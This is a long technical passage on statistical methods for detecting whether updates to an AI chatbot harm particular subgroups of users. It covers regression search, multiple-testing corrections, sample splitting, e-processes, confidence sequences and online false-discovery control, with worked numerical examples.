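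One of their safety studies used a method that could help compare versions. A language model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety filters flagged its conversations. The ratings and flagging rates usually agreed. Where they did not, the researchers found faults in the filters, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged advice on job applications.

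A monitor could similarly compare each cluster's average score under the old and new versions in an A/B test. It should cluster both versions' conversations together, using only the user's first request. If the clustering also used the chatbot's replies, a change in the chatbot's style could put the two versions' conversations into different clusters, leaving no cluster with both versions to compare.

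### Searching for what an update made worse

Most of these methods look for cases where one model does badly. To adapt them to an update, a monitor can take six steps.

1. Sample requests from before the update and run both versions on each, several times if the answers vary.
2. Score the answers with a measure that training does not use, and calculate the change for each request.
3. Cluster the requests that got clearly worse, using both the request and a short description of what went wrong.
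4. Name each cluster after comparing its members with similar requests that did not get worse.
5. Find every request in the sample that fits the name, including those that improved, and calculate the net change.
6. Collect fresh requests that fit the name and compare the two versions on them.

In an invented example, an operator samples 20,000 requests from a chatbot's log. The old version gives an acceptable answer to 17,000 of them and the new version to 17,200, so the average rises from 85% to 86%. The answers to 1,200 requests went from unacceptable to acceptable, and the answers to 1,000 went from acceptable to unacceptable.

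One cluster contains 50 of the requests that got worse answers, and a language model labels it "questions about children's medicines". The monitor then searches for similar questions that the new version answered well. Most of those give the child's weight in kilograms, while most of the failures give it in pounds.

| Name | Requests that fit | Got worse | Got better | Net change in acceptable answers |
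|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about children's medicines | 400 | 52 | 47 | −1.3 points |
| Questions about children's medicines that give a weight in pounds | 80 | 44 | 2 | −52.5 points |

The monitor might have dismissed the cluster under the first name, because the update helped other parents almost as often as it harmed these parents. The second name reveals that the new version sometimes treats pounds as kilograms. When it does, it recommends more than twice the correct dose for a child who weighs 40 pounds (18 kg).

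The monitor still needs to check this on requests that played no part in the search. The first sample had 80 such requests in 20,000, so finding another 300 takes about 75,000 more logged requests. Pharmacists mark both versions' answers to these 300 and accept 258 of the old version's (86%) and 141 of the new version's (47%). The fall of 39 points is smaller than the 52.5 points in the first sample, as expected, because the search favoured requests that happened to go badly. These requests are 0.4% of the total, so the fault lowers the overall average by about 0.16 points.

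If the log contains too few fresh requests, the monitor can write new ones or generate variations, as ProbeLLM does. It can use these to confirm that the fault exists, but not to measure how many users it affects. The final test also has to allow for the number of names the monitor checks.

Running old requests through a new version works best for single questions. In a long conversation, the user's later messages respond to the old version's answers, so they may not make sense as replies to the new version. The operator will miss harms that build up over many messages, such as growing dependence, without studying real conversations with both versions.

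### Blind spots

The embedding may leave out the property that matters. "My son weighs 40 lb" and "my son weighs 40 kg" are likely to have very similar embeddings, because they differ by one short word. Describing the mistake as well as the request helps, but only if the person or model writing the description identifies the mistake.

The same is true of the automated judge that scores the answers. If it also confuses pounds with kilograms, it will accept the dangerous doses, and those requests will never reach the clustering step. The judge's faults can also produce a convincing cluster. If it gives the new version's Portuguese answers lower scores because they are shorter, the search will report a group of Portuguese speakers whom the update may not have harmed. Having experts score new cases would expose that false alarm, but it would not recover the cases the judge wrongly accepted.

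The analyst chooses the number and size of the clusters. If the software divides the 1,000 requests that got worse into ten clusters averaging 100 requests each, the 44 about pounds could be hidden in a cluster called "health questions". With 200 clusters averaging five requests, the same 44 could be scattered across many clusters that each look too small to matter. Konforti and colleagues suggest adding clusters until the fit stops improving, but they tested this rule on only one artificial dataset. It is safer to try several settings and look for groups that keep appearing.

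A monitor can also estimate how much the whole search misses by planting known failures, an idea borrowed from the Domino benchmark. Someone picks ten kinds of request, replaces some of the new version's good answers to each with bad ones, and runs the search without telling the analyst which kinds they chose. If the analyst identifies only three of the ten, the search is missing most groups of that size. The real miss rate is probably higher, because the harmed groups may include some that nobody would think to plant.

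## Testing many subgroups without too many false alarms

If a monitor tests 200 slices after a harmless update, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, it will raise ten false alarms on average. If the slices do not overlap, the chance of getting no false alarms is about 1 in 29,000. With an update every five hours, the monitor would raise an average of 48 false alarms a day, and engineers who kept finding nothing wrong would soon stop investigating them. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence of a decline in each slice as the number of slices grows.

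### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

A *p-value* usually summarises the evidence that an update harmed a slice. It is the probability that an unharmed slice would show a loss at least as large as the measured one. The table shows three corrections applied to the same ten p-values. Each sets a limit for each slice.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit (5%) | Holm limit (5%) | Benjamini-Hochberg limit (10%) |
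|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.10 |
| Slices flagged | | 1 | 1 | 5 |

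The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests, at or below 5%.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee but compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. Here the second p-value, 0.006, is just above its limit of 0.0056. If it had been 0.0055, Holm's method would have flagged the slice, but Bonferroni would not. Holm's method never flags fewer slices than Bonferroni, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is simplicity.

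The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. It finds the last slice in the list whose p-value is within its limit, then flags that slice and every slice above it. If all ten slices were unharmed, an average of 0.3 slices would have a p-value of 0.03 or less. Five slices do, so chance would account for about 0.3 of the five flags, or 6%. Also flagging the sixth slice would raise the estimate to 2 out of 6, or 33%, which is above the permitted 10%.

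The looser 10% level explains little of the difference between the methods, because Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% would still flag four slices. The number of slices tested matters more. If the same ten slices were part of a list of 200, with the other 190 p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, none of the three methods would flag anything.

A false discovery rate of 10% is an average over many audits, so half the alarms in a particular audit could be false. When an update harms nobody, every alarm is false. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% raises one or more alarms after at most a tenth of such updates, if its assumptions hold.

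### Investigating a slice and certifying it

The false discovery rate suits a monitor who is choosing what to investigate. If nine of ten flagged slices have a real problem, someone loses a few hours reading answers from the tenth. Xie and colleagues used this standard when they searched Snap's A/B tests.

Certifying that an update harmed no slice calls for controlling the family-wise error rate, because after even one false certificate nobody has a reason to check the harmed slice again, and correct certificates for other slices do not help its members.

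A certificate also needs the non-inferiority test described earlier, because failing to find a loss does not rule one out.

If the operator issues one certificate for the whole list, and only when every slice passes, each slice can be tested at 5% without correcting for the number of slices. The certificate can be false only if every harmed slice passes its test, and each has at most a 5% chance of passing. An operator who instead certifies whichever slices pass needs a correction, because each harmed slice is another chance of a false certificate.

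The single certificate is hard to earn because every slice must pass. In the earlier example, a non-inferiority test with 450 cases per version gave an unharmed slice an 80% chance of passing. With 50 separate unharmed slices of that size, the chance that all of them pass is about 1 in 70,000. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,300 cases per version from each slice.

### What to compare each slice with

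The number of tests depends on which groups are compared. Comparing every pair among 200 slices takes 19,900 tests, so Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.0000025. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free toolbox for testing medical imaging models, needs far fewer tests because it compares each slice only with its complement. It then applies Holm's correction. Fixing the comparison in advance also stops an analyst from looking at the results first and testing only the pairs that seem far apart.

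In this toolbox, a slice's complement contains only the people who differ on every attribute that defines the slice, so the complement of women under 25 is men aged 25 and over. Comparing a slice with this complement can hide a harm that depends on a combination of attributes. In the earlier example with two devices and two languages, the update lowered success by 9 points for both Portuguese speakers on phones and English speakers on computers. Each group is the other's complement, so comparing their changes would show no difference.

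Comparing subgroups can also reveal differences that have little to do with how well a model works. In Sutariya and Petersen's test on photographs of skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between subgroups but the AUC did not. They attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to differences in how common cancer was in each subgroup.

Comparing the old and new versions within each slice avoids both problems and also needs only one test per slice.

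### What overlapping slices do to the corrections

In practice, slices overlap. A Portuguese speaker using a phone belongs to the slices for Portuguese, for phones and for both. If that person gets bad results one week by chance, all three slices look worse, so false alarms tend to come in clusters.

Bonferroni and Holm still keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% when slices overlap, but they become stricter than necessary. In the extreme case where ten slices contain exactly the same people, there is only one chance of a false alarm, yet Bonferroni still divides the 5% by ten.

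Overlap between groups affects whether Benjamini-Hochberg is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) prove that the guarantee holds in large samples if the groups do not overlap or the outcome is yes or no. Their proof also assumes a known standard of comparison, such as a fixed target. They expect the method to work more widely, and in their simulations the false discovery rate stayed well below the permitted 10% even when the assumptions failed. Counting negative flips gives a yes-or-no outcome, but subtracting improvements gives each case three possible outcomes (worse, unchanged, better). When groups overlap, a monitor who subtracts improvements must therefore rely on Cherian and Candès's expectation that the method works beyond the conditions they proved.

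As with DriftInspector, one fault can trigger flags in many overlapping slices. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, those correct flags also loosen the significance threshold for the other slices, so a false alarm about an unrelated slice becomes more likely. An engineer should group overlapping flags before deciding how many faults to look for.

### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

Cherian and Candès also show how to set a margin of error for every group while accounting for overlap among the groups. Their method uses the *bootstrap*, which estimates how much results vary by chance by repeatedly resampling the data.

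1. Draw cases at random from the audit data, allowing repeats, until the new dataset is as large as the original.
2. Calculate how far each group's result in the new dataset is from its result in the original, and adjust for the group's size.
3. Record the largest of these differences across all the groups.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, and find the value that the largest difference stays below 95% of the time.
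5. Use that value to set a margin of error for every group.

The margins allow for the largest error across all the groups, so with large samples there is a 95% chance that every bound is correct. Overlapping groups share cases, so their estimates rise and fall together in the resampled data. The margins account for this, which makes them less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which is stricter than necessary.

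The bounds can still be loose. In one test, Cherian and Candès had 4,000 cases and 1,275 overlapping groups, each covering a different range of inputs. The success rate was supposed to be 90%, but they could guarantee only 80.2% or more in every group that covered a fifth of the full range.

The bounds are loosest for small groups. A group a quarter as large as another has a margin twice as wide, as long as both are above a chosen minimum size. Cherian and Candès set this minimum at 1% of the data. Below it, their formula widens the margin much faster to keep the calculation stable, so a group with 0.25% of the data has a margin 16 times as wide as a group with 1%. A lower minimum would help such groups, but the bounds might become less reliable.

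To flag groups, they use a separate procedure that estimates a p-value for each group and applies Benjamini-Hochberg. They tested it on data from 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, the reoffending software mentioned earlier. The groups were combinations of race, sex and age, and their number is given as 58 in one part of the paper and 48 in another. The false positive rate was the share of non-reoffenders who were labelled high-risk. They flagged a group if the evidence showed that its rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, allowing a false discovery rate of 10%.

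Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate among Black defendants. This audit traced the problem within that group to younger people, and it also flagged nearly every other group under 25. An audit by race alone could have missed that the software overestimates the risk of young people in general.

Using the same data, however, Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that, among defendants labelled high-risk, the reoffending rate was at least 1.87 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. By that measure, a high-risk label was more often right for Black defendants, but careful statistics cannot determine which measure matters.

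*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces the resampling with a calculation. It starts with equal weight on every case and finds the smallest change in the weights that would make the disparities disappear. If that change is large, chance is a poor explanation for the disparities.

The new method's main gains are accuracy and speed. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 cases, its 95% confidence regions contained the true values 94–95% of the time, compared with 89–93% for a basic version of the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 cases, a full set of simulations took 50 minutes with the bootstrap, 28 minutes with the new method and about two seconds with a simplified form of it. The speed matters to an operator with a new version every few hours.

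The method has two drawbacks for a monitor. Its guarantee for flagging covers only groups that do not overlap. It also issues a certificate of fairness whenever the data fail to show a disparity, so collecting very little data makes a certificate easier to get. Cherian and Candès instead require evidence that a group is within the tolerance before certifying it, which is safer.

### Why a search result needs fresh data

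A search tends to pick slices that look bad by luck, so testing a slice on the same data used to find it gives a misleadingly small p-value. Among 200 unharmed slices that do not overlap, the smallest p-value is about 0.005 on average, so a test at the 5% level on the same data will almost certainly flag the worst slice as harmed.

A Bonferroni correction can account for every slice the search considered if the number of slices is known. Bounds that hold for every slice in a fixed collection at once also remain valid for whichever slice the search selects. But when a language model names slices after reading a set of failures, nobody can count the slices it might have named.

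*Sample splitting*, which honest causal trees also use, avoids the problem. The monitor searches for slices in a random part of the data (the discovery set), then tests only those slices on the rest (the holdout). Cherian and Candès suggest the same approach for unlimited collections of groups, for example by using a decision tree to choose the groups from one part of the data.

Splitting the data reduces the amount needed only if the monitor searches many slices. The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to a fall from 90% to 85%, for a monitor that splits the data in half and tests five slices on the holdout half.

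| Slices searched | Cases needed per version, testing every slice on all the data | Cases needed per version, with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,760 | 2,000 |
| 192,099 (the census search described earlier) | 3,100 | 2,000 |

The figures for splitting assume that the search finds the harmed slice in the discovery half, which is not certain.

Bissoto and colleagues split their chest X-ray data, forming 15 groups on about 22,000 images and assigning another 22,000 to the same groups. They then compared each group's new images with all the other new images, using a Bonferroni correction. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 groups, so luck in the search does not explain those gaps. The AUC differed significantly in only one. The share of images showing an enlarged heart ranged from 8% to 61% across groups, so some of the differences in accuracy probably reflect how common the condition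 was.

A holdout can test a given question only once. If a slice fails and the monitor redefines the slice until it passes, the holdout has become part of the search.

### JANUS: checking explanations against decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure for testing explanations of a language model's errors. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it subtracts the error rate on questions without the property from the error rate on questions with it.

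To see how large a difference chance can produce, they create *decoys*. A decoy takes one property's yes and no labels and shuffles them among the questions, which keeps the group sizes but removes any real link with the errors. At a threshold $\tau$, the estimated share of false findings is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1, R(\tau))},$$

where $L$ is the number of real properties, $K$ is the number of decoys, and $R(\tau)$ and $D(\tau)$ are the numbers of each with a difference of at least $\tau$. Suppose that 8 of 40 properties and 4 of 200 decoys show a difference of 20 points or more. The decoys suggest that 40/200 × 4 = 0.8 of the eight findings are false, or 10%.

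JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the surviving properties on holdout data, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least 10 points.

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions with a known source of difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to find a code in a set of linked tables and answered 102 questions correctly. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five of these overlap and point to one weakness with long chains of lookups, where the error rate was 65%, compared with 7.5% for short chains. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows came late in the tables.

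On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, JANUS confirmed no subgroups, while SliceLine, run on the same answers, reported subgroups with error rates of 55–57% and 85–93%. Such results need checking on held-out data. In a separate analysis of LongBench, questions about texts dense with names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than the rest in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the holdout set.

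The empty results are only weak evidence against smaller problems. Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors so that no real pattern remained. They measured power by simulating one property with a real effect.

| Audit | Questions for discovery / holdout | False report by JANUS | False report by Benjamini-Hochberg | JANUS confirms a real 5-point difference | JANUS confirms a real 15-point difference |
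|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 80 / 80 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| MuSiQue | 75 / 75 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 9.7% |
| LongBench v2 | 55 / 60 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

The false-report columns give the chance that each method confirms at least one pattern when none exists. Both methods use the same holdout check. JANUS rarely confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 points. In the LongBench setting, it was more likely to confirm a pattern when none existed than to confirm a real 15-point difference. For it to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference, the difference had to be about 36 points in the first two settings and 47 in the third.

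JANUS has no formal guarantee on its false discovery rate. With few decoys, it can estimate that rate as zero because no decoy reached the threshold, even though a result could easily reach it by chance. On LongBench, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the chance of a false report from 8.4% to 3.7%, which was still higher than with Benjamini-Hochberg. In the linked tables, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% found the same six properties as JANUS.

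There is therefore little reason to use decoys instead of ordinary p-values when monitoring a fixed list of yes-or-no properties. The more useful parts of JANUS are writing down the list first and checking it on a holdout, which work with either method.

### Who pays for a strict correction

A stricter correction reduces false alarms but makes real declines harder to detect in slices with little data. The table shows the chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85%.

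| Cases in the slice, per version | No correction | Bonferroni for 200 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 2% |
| 680 | 80% | 19% |
| 5,000 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The largest slice loses almost nothing from the correction, while a real loss in the smallest becomes nearly undetectable.

There is still a good case for being strict about false alarms. Investigating them takes time away from real problems, and a team that has seen many may dismiss a real alarm. An operator who withdraws a good update because of a false alarm also takes its benefits away from the people it helped, who may include people in other small groups.

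The case for leniency is that missing a real harm can be worse than raising a false alarm. A false alarm about children's medicines wastes a pharmacist's afternoon, whereas a missed problem could lead to a poisoning. Drug regulators have faced the same choice. In *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a set of slides on a European guideline for clinical trials, Benda (2017) calls adjusting for multiple tests "counterproductive" when the tests serve to flag a possible safety risk, but keeps the control of error across the whole study for confirmatory conclusions.

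That division seems right for AI updates too. The threshold can be loose for an alarm that leads someone to read more answers, but it should be strict for a decision to withdraw or certify an update.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose a separate test for each purpose. At the settings they used, their strict test flags a disparity exactly at the tolerance 5% of the time, and their most sensitive screening test flags it 12.6% of the time. By their large-sample formulas, if the strict test has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the screening test has a 62% chance. If the strict test's threshold were loosened so that it also flagged a disparity at the tolerance 12.6% of the time, its chance of detecting the same violation would be 69%. Part of the screening test compares two random halves of the same group, which adds false alarms but no information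 about the disparity. A monitor who wants more sensitivity can therefore loosen the threshold of an ordinary test instead.

Three other remedies give small or high-risk slices more protection without giving up control of false alarms.

Bonferroni can **weight slices by severity**, giving a larger part of the 5% to those with the worst potential harms. The monitor could give four slices with potentially fatal harms 0.5% each and share the remaining 3% among the other 196. With 680 cases per version, the chance of detecting the 5-point fall rises from 19% to 50% in the four slices and drops only from 19% to 16% in the others. The monitor must set the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise the weights could be chosen to flag whatever looks bad.

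In hierarchical testing, the monitor could sort the 200 slices into ten broad groups of 20, test each group at 0.5%, and test the slices inside a group only if the group's test detects a loss. Each slice is still tested at 0.025%, as under Bonferroni, and the family-wise error rate stays at 5% even with the ten added tests. The group tests help when one fault affects many slices slightly. If every slice in a group has 680 cases per version and falls from 90% to 88.5%, the group test detects the loss 88% of the time, while a test of any one slice would detect it less than 1% of the time. However, gains in some slices can cancel losses in others, so the group test may miss the loss and the monitor would never test the harmed slices.

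**Fresh targeted samples.** The monitor could first test all 200 slices at the 5% level without a correction, then collect new cases only from the slices that fail. Suppose 12 slices fail, of which about ten are false alarms. The second round then needs a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests instead of 200, and detecting a 5-point fall 80% of the time takes about 1,200 fresh cases per version from each slice. A harmed slice with 680 cases in the first round has an 80% chance of being flagged and then an 80% chance of being confirmed, or 64% overall, compared with 19% for a single round with Bonferroni.

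Fresh samples offer the largest gain but require the most work, because someone may have to mark nearly 29,000 new answers. This also takes time, and the operator has to decide whether to leave the update in place meanwhile. These calculations cover one update with a fixed number of looks at the data, whereas *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops tests for auditors who keep looking as results arrive.

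Some slices will never have 1,200 cases. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit method for models that predict patients' risks. The method marks groups below a minimum size as too small instead of testing them, and reports how large a difference the audit could have detected. A monitor can similarly report each slice as "loss found", "loss ruled out" or "not enough data". Slices marked "not enough data" still need one of the other checks described earlier, such as expert marking.

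## Testing again and again as the system changes

The corrections described so far deal with one update at a time. If a system updates every five hours, or about 34 times a week, testing 200 unharmed slices at the 5% level without a correction raises about 340 false alarms a week. A Bonferroni correction greatly reduces that number, but it still allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at each update, so false alarms could occur at nearly 90 updates a year.

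Repetition also causes trouble within a single test if the monitor keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look bad.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A 5% p-value threshold keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% only if the monitor chooses in advance when to test and tests once. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers compare two equally good treatments by repeating a 5% test as data accumulate.

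| Number of looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The chance of at least one false alarm rises slowly because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. It still approaches 100% if testing never stops, because new data eventually outweigh the old. Once a test has a hundred times as many cases as it had at an earlier look, the early cases are only 1% of the total, so the new result is nearly independent of the earlier one and has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. Endless testing produces an unlimited number of these nearly independent results.

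In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) show a dashboard from a commercial A/B testing platform on which a comparison of two identical versions crossed the usual threshold for significance. They calculate that constant checking can more than double the false-alarm rate with 10,000 samples. They argue for changing the statistics rather than blaming the people who check, because an operator who sees signs of serious harm on the first day has good reason to act before the week is over.

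### Evidence that a monitor can check at any time

A test is an attempt to disprove a *null hypothesis*, such as "this slice's accuracy is at least 90%". An *e-process* is a running measure of the evidence against the null hypothesis. It starts at 1 and never goes below zero. If the null hypothesis is true, the average value of the e-process when monitoring stops is at most 1, even if the choice of when to stop depends on the results so far.

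This property limits false alarms. Suppose the monitor stops when the evidence reaches 20, and this happens with probability *p* when the null hypothesis is true. The average value at stopping is then at least 20*p*. Since this average cannot exceed 1, *p* is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks the data.

To build an e-process for the 90% example, the monitor bets on a specific alternative, such as an accuracy of 80%. For each case, the monitor multiplies the evidence by the probability of the result at 80% accuracy divided by its probability at 90%. An error doubles the evidence (0.2/0.1 = 2), and a success multiplies it by 8/9 (0.8/0.9).

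| Case | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error | 2.0 |
| 2 | Success | 1.8 |
| 3 | Error | 3.6 |
| 4 | Error | 7.1 |
| 5 | Success | 6.3 |
| 6 | Success | 5.6 |
| 7 | Error | 11.2 |
| 8 | Error | 22.5 |

Five errors and three successes take the evidence past 20, so the alarm sounds at case 8. If the accuracy were 90%, the average multiplier would be 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the evidence would not tend to grow. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes such evidence as the money of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that would not favour the gambler if the hypothesis were true.

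If the accuracy has fallen to 80%, the e-process takes about 75 cases on average to raise an alarm. A conventional one-sided test with a fixed size needs about 69 cases for 80% power, so being able to check at any time requires few extra cases here. If the accuracy has fallen to 60%, the e-process needs only about 16 cases.

With a bet on 80%, the evidence tends to shrink whenever the true accuracy is above about 85.5%, so the monitor would probably never detect a fall to 87%. To avoid this, the monitor can divide the starting unit among several bets, for instance on 88%, 80% and 60%, and add up the results, or it can adjust the bet as data come in. Both methods keep the guarantee as long as the monitor fixes each bet before seeing the case it applies to.

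A monitor can also use an e-process to compare two versions on the same cases. The null hypothesis is that the new version corrects at least as many answers as it gets newly wrong. Suppose the monitor bets on the rates in the earlier paired example, where 7% of cases went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. Each case that gets worse multiplies the evidence by 14/9, each case that gets better multiplies it by 4/9, and the other cases don't change it. If those rates are correct, the alarm goes off after about 220 cases on average.

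### Confidence sequences

To estimate how large a loss is, which an alarm doesn't show, the monitor can use a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, updated after every case, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at one moment chosen in advance.

*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes how to build one. The monitor runs a separate e-process against each possible value and keeps the values for which the evidence against them is still below 20. The table shows the result for a slice with 85% of answers correct when the monitor spreads its bets evenly over all accuracies from 0 to 100%.

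| Marked cases | Ordinary 95% interval | 95% confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78–92% | 71–94% |
| 1,000 | 83–87% | 81–89% |

After 1,000 cases, we can conclude that accuracy is below 90%, and this conclusion would be valid even if someone had checked the results every hour.

The wider intervals can make a test take longer. Johari and colleagues compared their method with fixed-size tests on data from more than 40,000 past experiments. When the fixed test was the right size for the true effect, their method sometimes needed two to three times as many cases. When the fixed test's size was based on a guess about the effect that was off by 30% or 50%, their method usually finished much sooner. The second comparison seems more relevant to monitoring, because people monitoring a system rarely know in advance how badly an update will hurt a slice.

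### A budget for an endless series of tests

An e-process controls false positives when we test one hypothesis repeatedly, but a system that keeps changing also gives us new hypotheses to test. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, and here new ones keep arriving.

The simplest method, *alpha-spending*, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm among all future tests. If the first test gets half and each later test gets half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.005%. Reducing the shares more slowly helps, but they must still shrink towards zero, until the monitor can detect almost nothing.

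*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods that control the false discovery rate instead. The original method, *alpha-investing*, treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery adds some back. Discoveries can add to the budget because the false discovery rate is the share of alarms that are false. If one alarm in ten may be false, a monitor that finds more real losses can also raise more false alarms.

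LORD++, a later method, sets the limit for test *t* at

$$\alpha_t = w_0\gamma_t + (\alpha - w_0)\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\sum_{j \ge 2}\gamma_{t-\tau_j}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the permitted false discovery rate, $w_0$ is the starting budget, and $\tau_j$ is the test that produced discovery *j*. The formula counts only discoveries made before test *t*. The numbers $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \ldots$ add up to 1 and determine how each allotment is divided among later tests. In this example, $\alpha$ is 10%, $w_0$ is 5%, and half of each allotment goes to the next test, a quarter to the one after, and so on.

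| Test | From the starting budget | From the first discovery | From the second discovery | Limit for the p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50% | | | 2.50% | Nothing found |
| 2 | 1.25% | | | 1.25% | Nothing found |
| 3 | 0.63% | | | 0.63% | Loss found |
| 4 | 0.31% | 2.50% | | 2.81% | Nothing found |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1.25% | | 1.41% | Loss found |
| 6 | 0.08% | 0.63% | 5.00% | 5.70% | |

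*SAFFRON* (2018) introduced a method that saves more of the budget when many tests involve real effects. A test whose p-value is below a cutoff such as 0.5 uses none of the budget, but the starting budget and the refunds are smaller.

Robertson and colleagues applied these methods to 172,328 tests of how genes affect mice. Alpha-spending found 795 effects, LORD++ found 8,517 and SAFFRON found 14,268. Benjamini-Hochberg, applied to all the results at once, found 12,907. But in a cancer trial with only seven treatments, LORD++ found no effects, while SAFFRON and Benjamini-Hochberg each found two. The budget methods work best with more than about a thousand tests. A monitor that tests 200 slices at each of 34 updates a week runs 6,800 tests a week.

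If dozens of updates in a row harm nobody, the tests make no discoveries and use up nearly the whole budget, so the monitor may miss a harmful update when one finally arrives. Robertson and colleagues call this *alpha-death*, and it is a particular danger for careful operators. The opposite problem, *piggybacking*, follows a run of discoveries, which can loosen the limits so much that false alarms multiply for a while. A single fault that persists through ten versions could cause this, because each detection restores part of the budget. Methods that gradually give less weight to old results reduce both problems.

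LORD++ and SAFFRON also have their strongest guarantees when tests are independent. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantees to some positively related tests that occur close together. A monitor's tests can be related over much longer periods because the slices overlap and every comparison may reuse the same frozen baseline.

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, offer a method called e-LOND that works however the tests are related. It raises an alarm when the evidence reaches $1/\alpha_t$, with

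$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(\text{discoveries so far} + 1).$$

If a monitor allows a 10% false discovery rate and splits the budget equally among one week's 6,800 tests, the first alarm requires evidence of 68,000. After nine discoveries, 6,800 is enough. In the example with 90% and 80% accuracy, reaching 68,000 takes about 255 cases instead of 75. The extra cases are hard to collect for small slices, which is a good reason not to treat every slice in every version as a new question.

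### When a slice gets worse after a good period

A monitor could instead run one e-process per slice for as long as the product exists, but a long good record would then delay the alarm. Suppose a slice is 90% accurate for 1,000 cases and then falls to 80%. During the good period, 100 errors and 900 successes reduce the evidence to about 10⁻¹⁶, and it takes about 900 more cases to recover.

*Change detection* avoids the delay by opening a new bet at every case. If $m_t$ is the multiplier for case *t*, the *Shiryaev-Roberts* method tracks

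$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,m_t, \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

The added 1 is the stake for a new bet that the decline starts now. Old bets lose money while the slice does well, but the bet that opens when the decline begins has no past losses to recover.

The guarantee is different because this total tends to grow over time even when nothing is wrong, so a false alarm will eventually occur. A threshold of *A* guarantees that, if nothing changes, a false alarm takes at least *A* cases on average. For a slice with 500 marked cases a week, a threshold of 26,000 means no more than about one false alarm a year. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% then takes at most about 235 cases on average, however long the good period lasted. With 200 such slices, there would be up to four false alarms a week on average.

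*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) takes a different approach to the same problem, and its detection delay also shrinks as the loss gets larger.

Many changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an alarm should respond only to a significant rise in errors. Measuring errors requires someone to mark the system's answers, which can take weeks. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a test that uses only the inputs. It could warn earlier, but it can't be relied on to detect a new kind of mistake on familiar inputs.

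Checking for any change at all is most useful to customers who do not control the model. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, studied software that drafts doctors' notes at a California hospital system. They point out that suppliers often change such products without announcing it.

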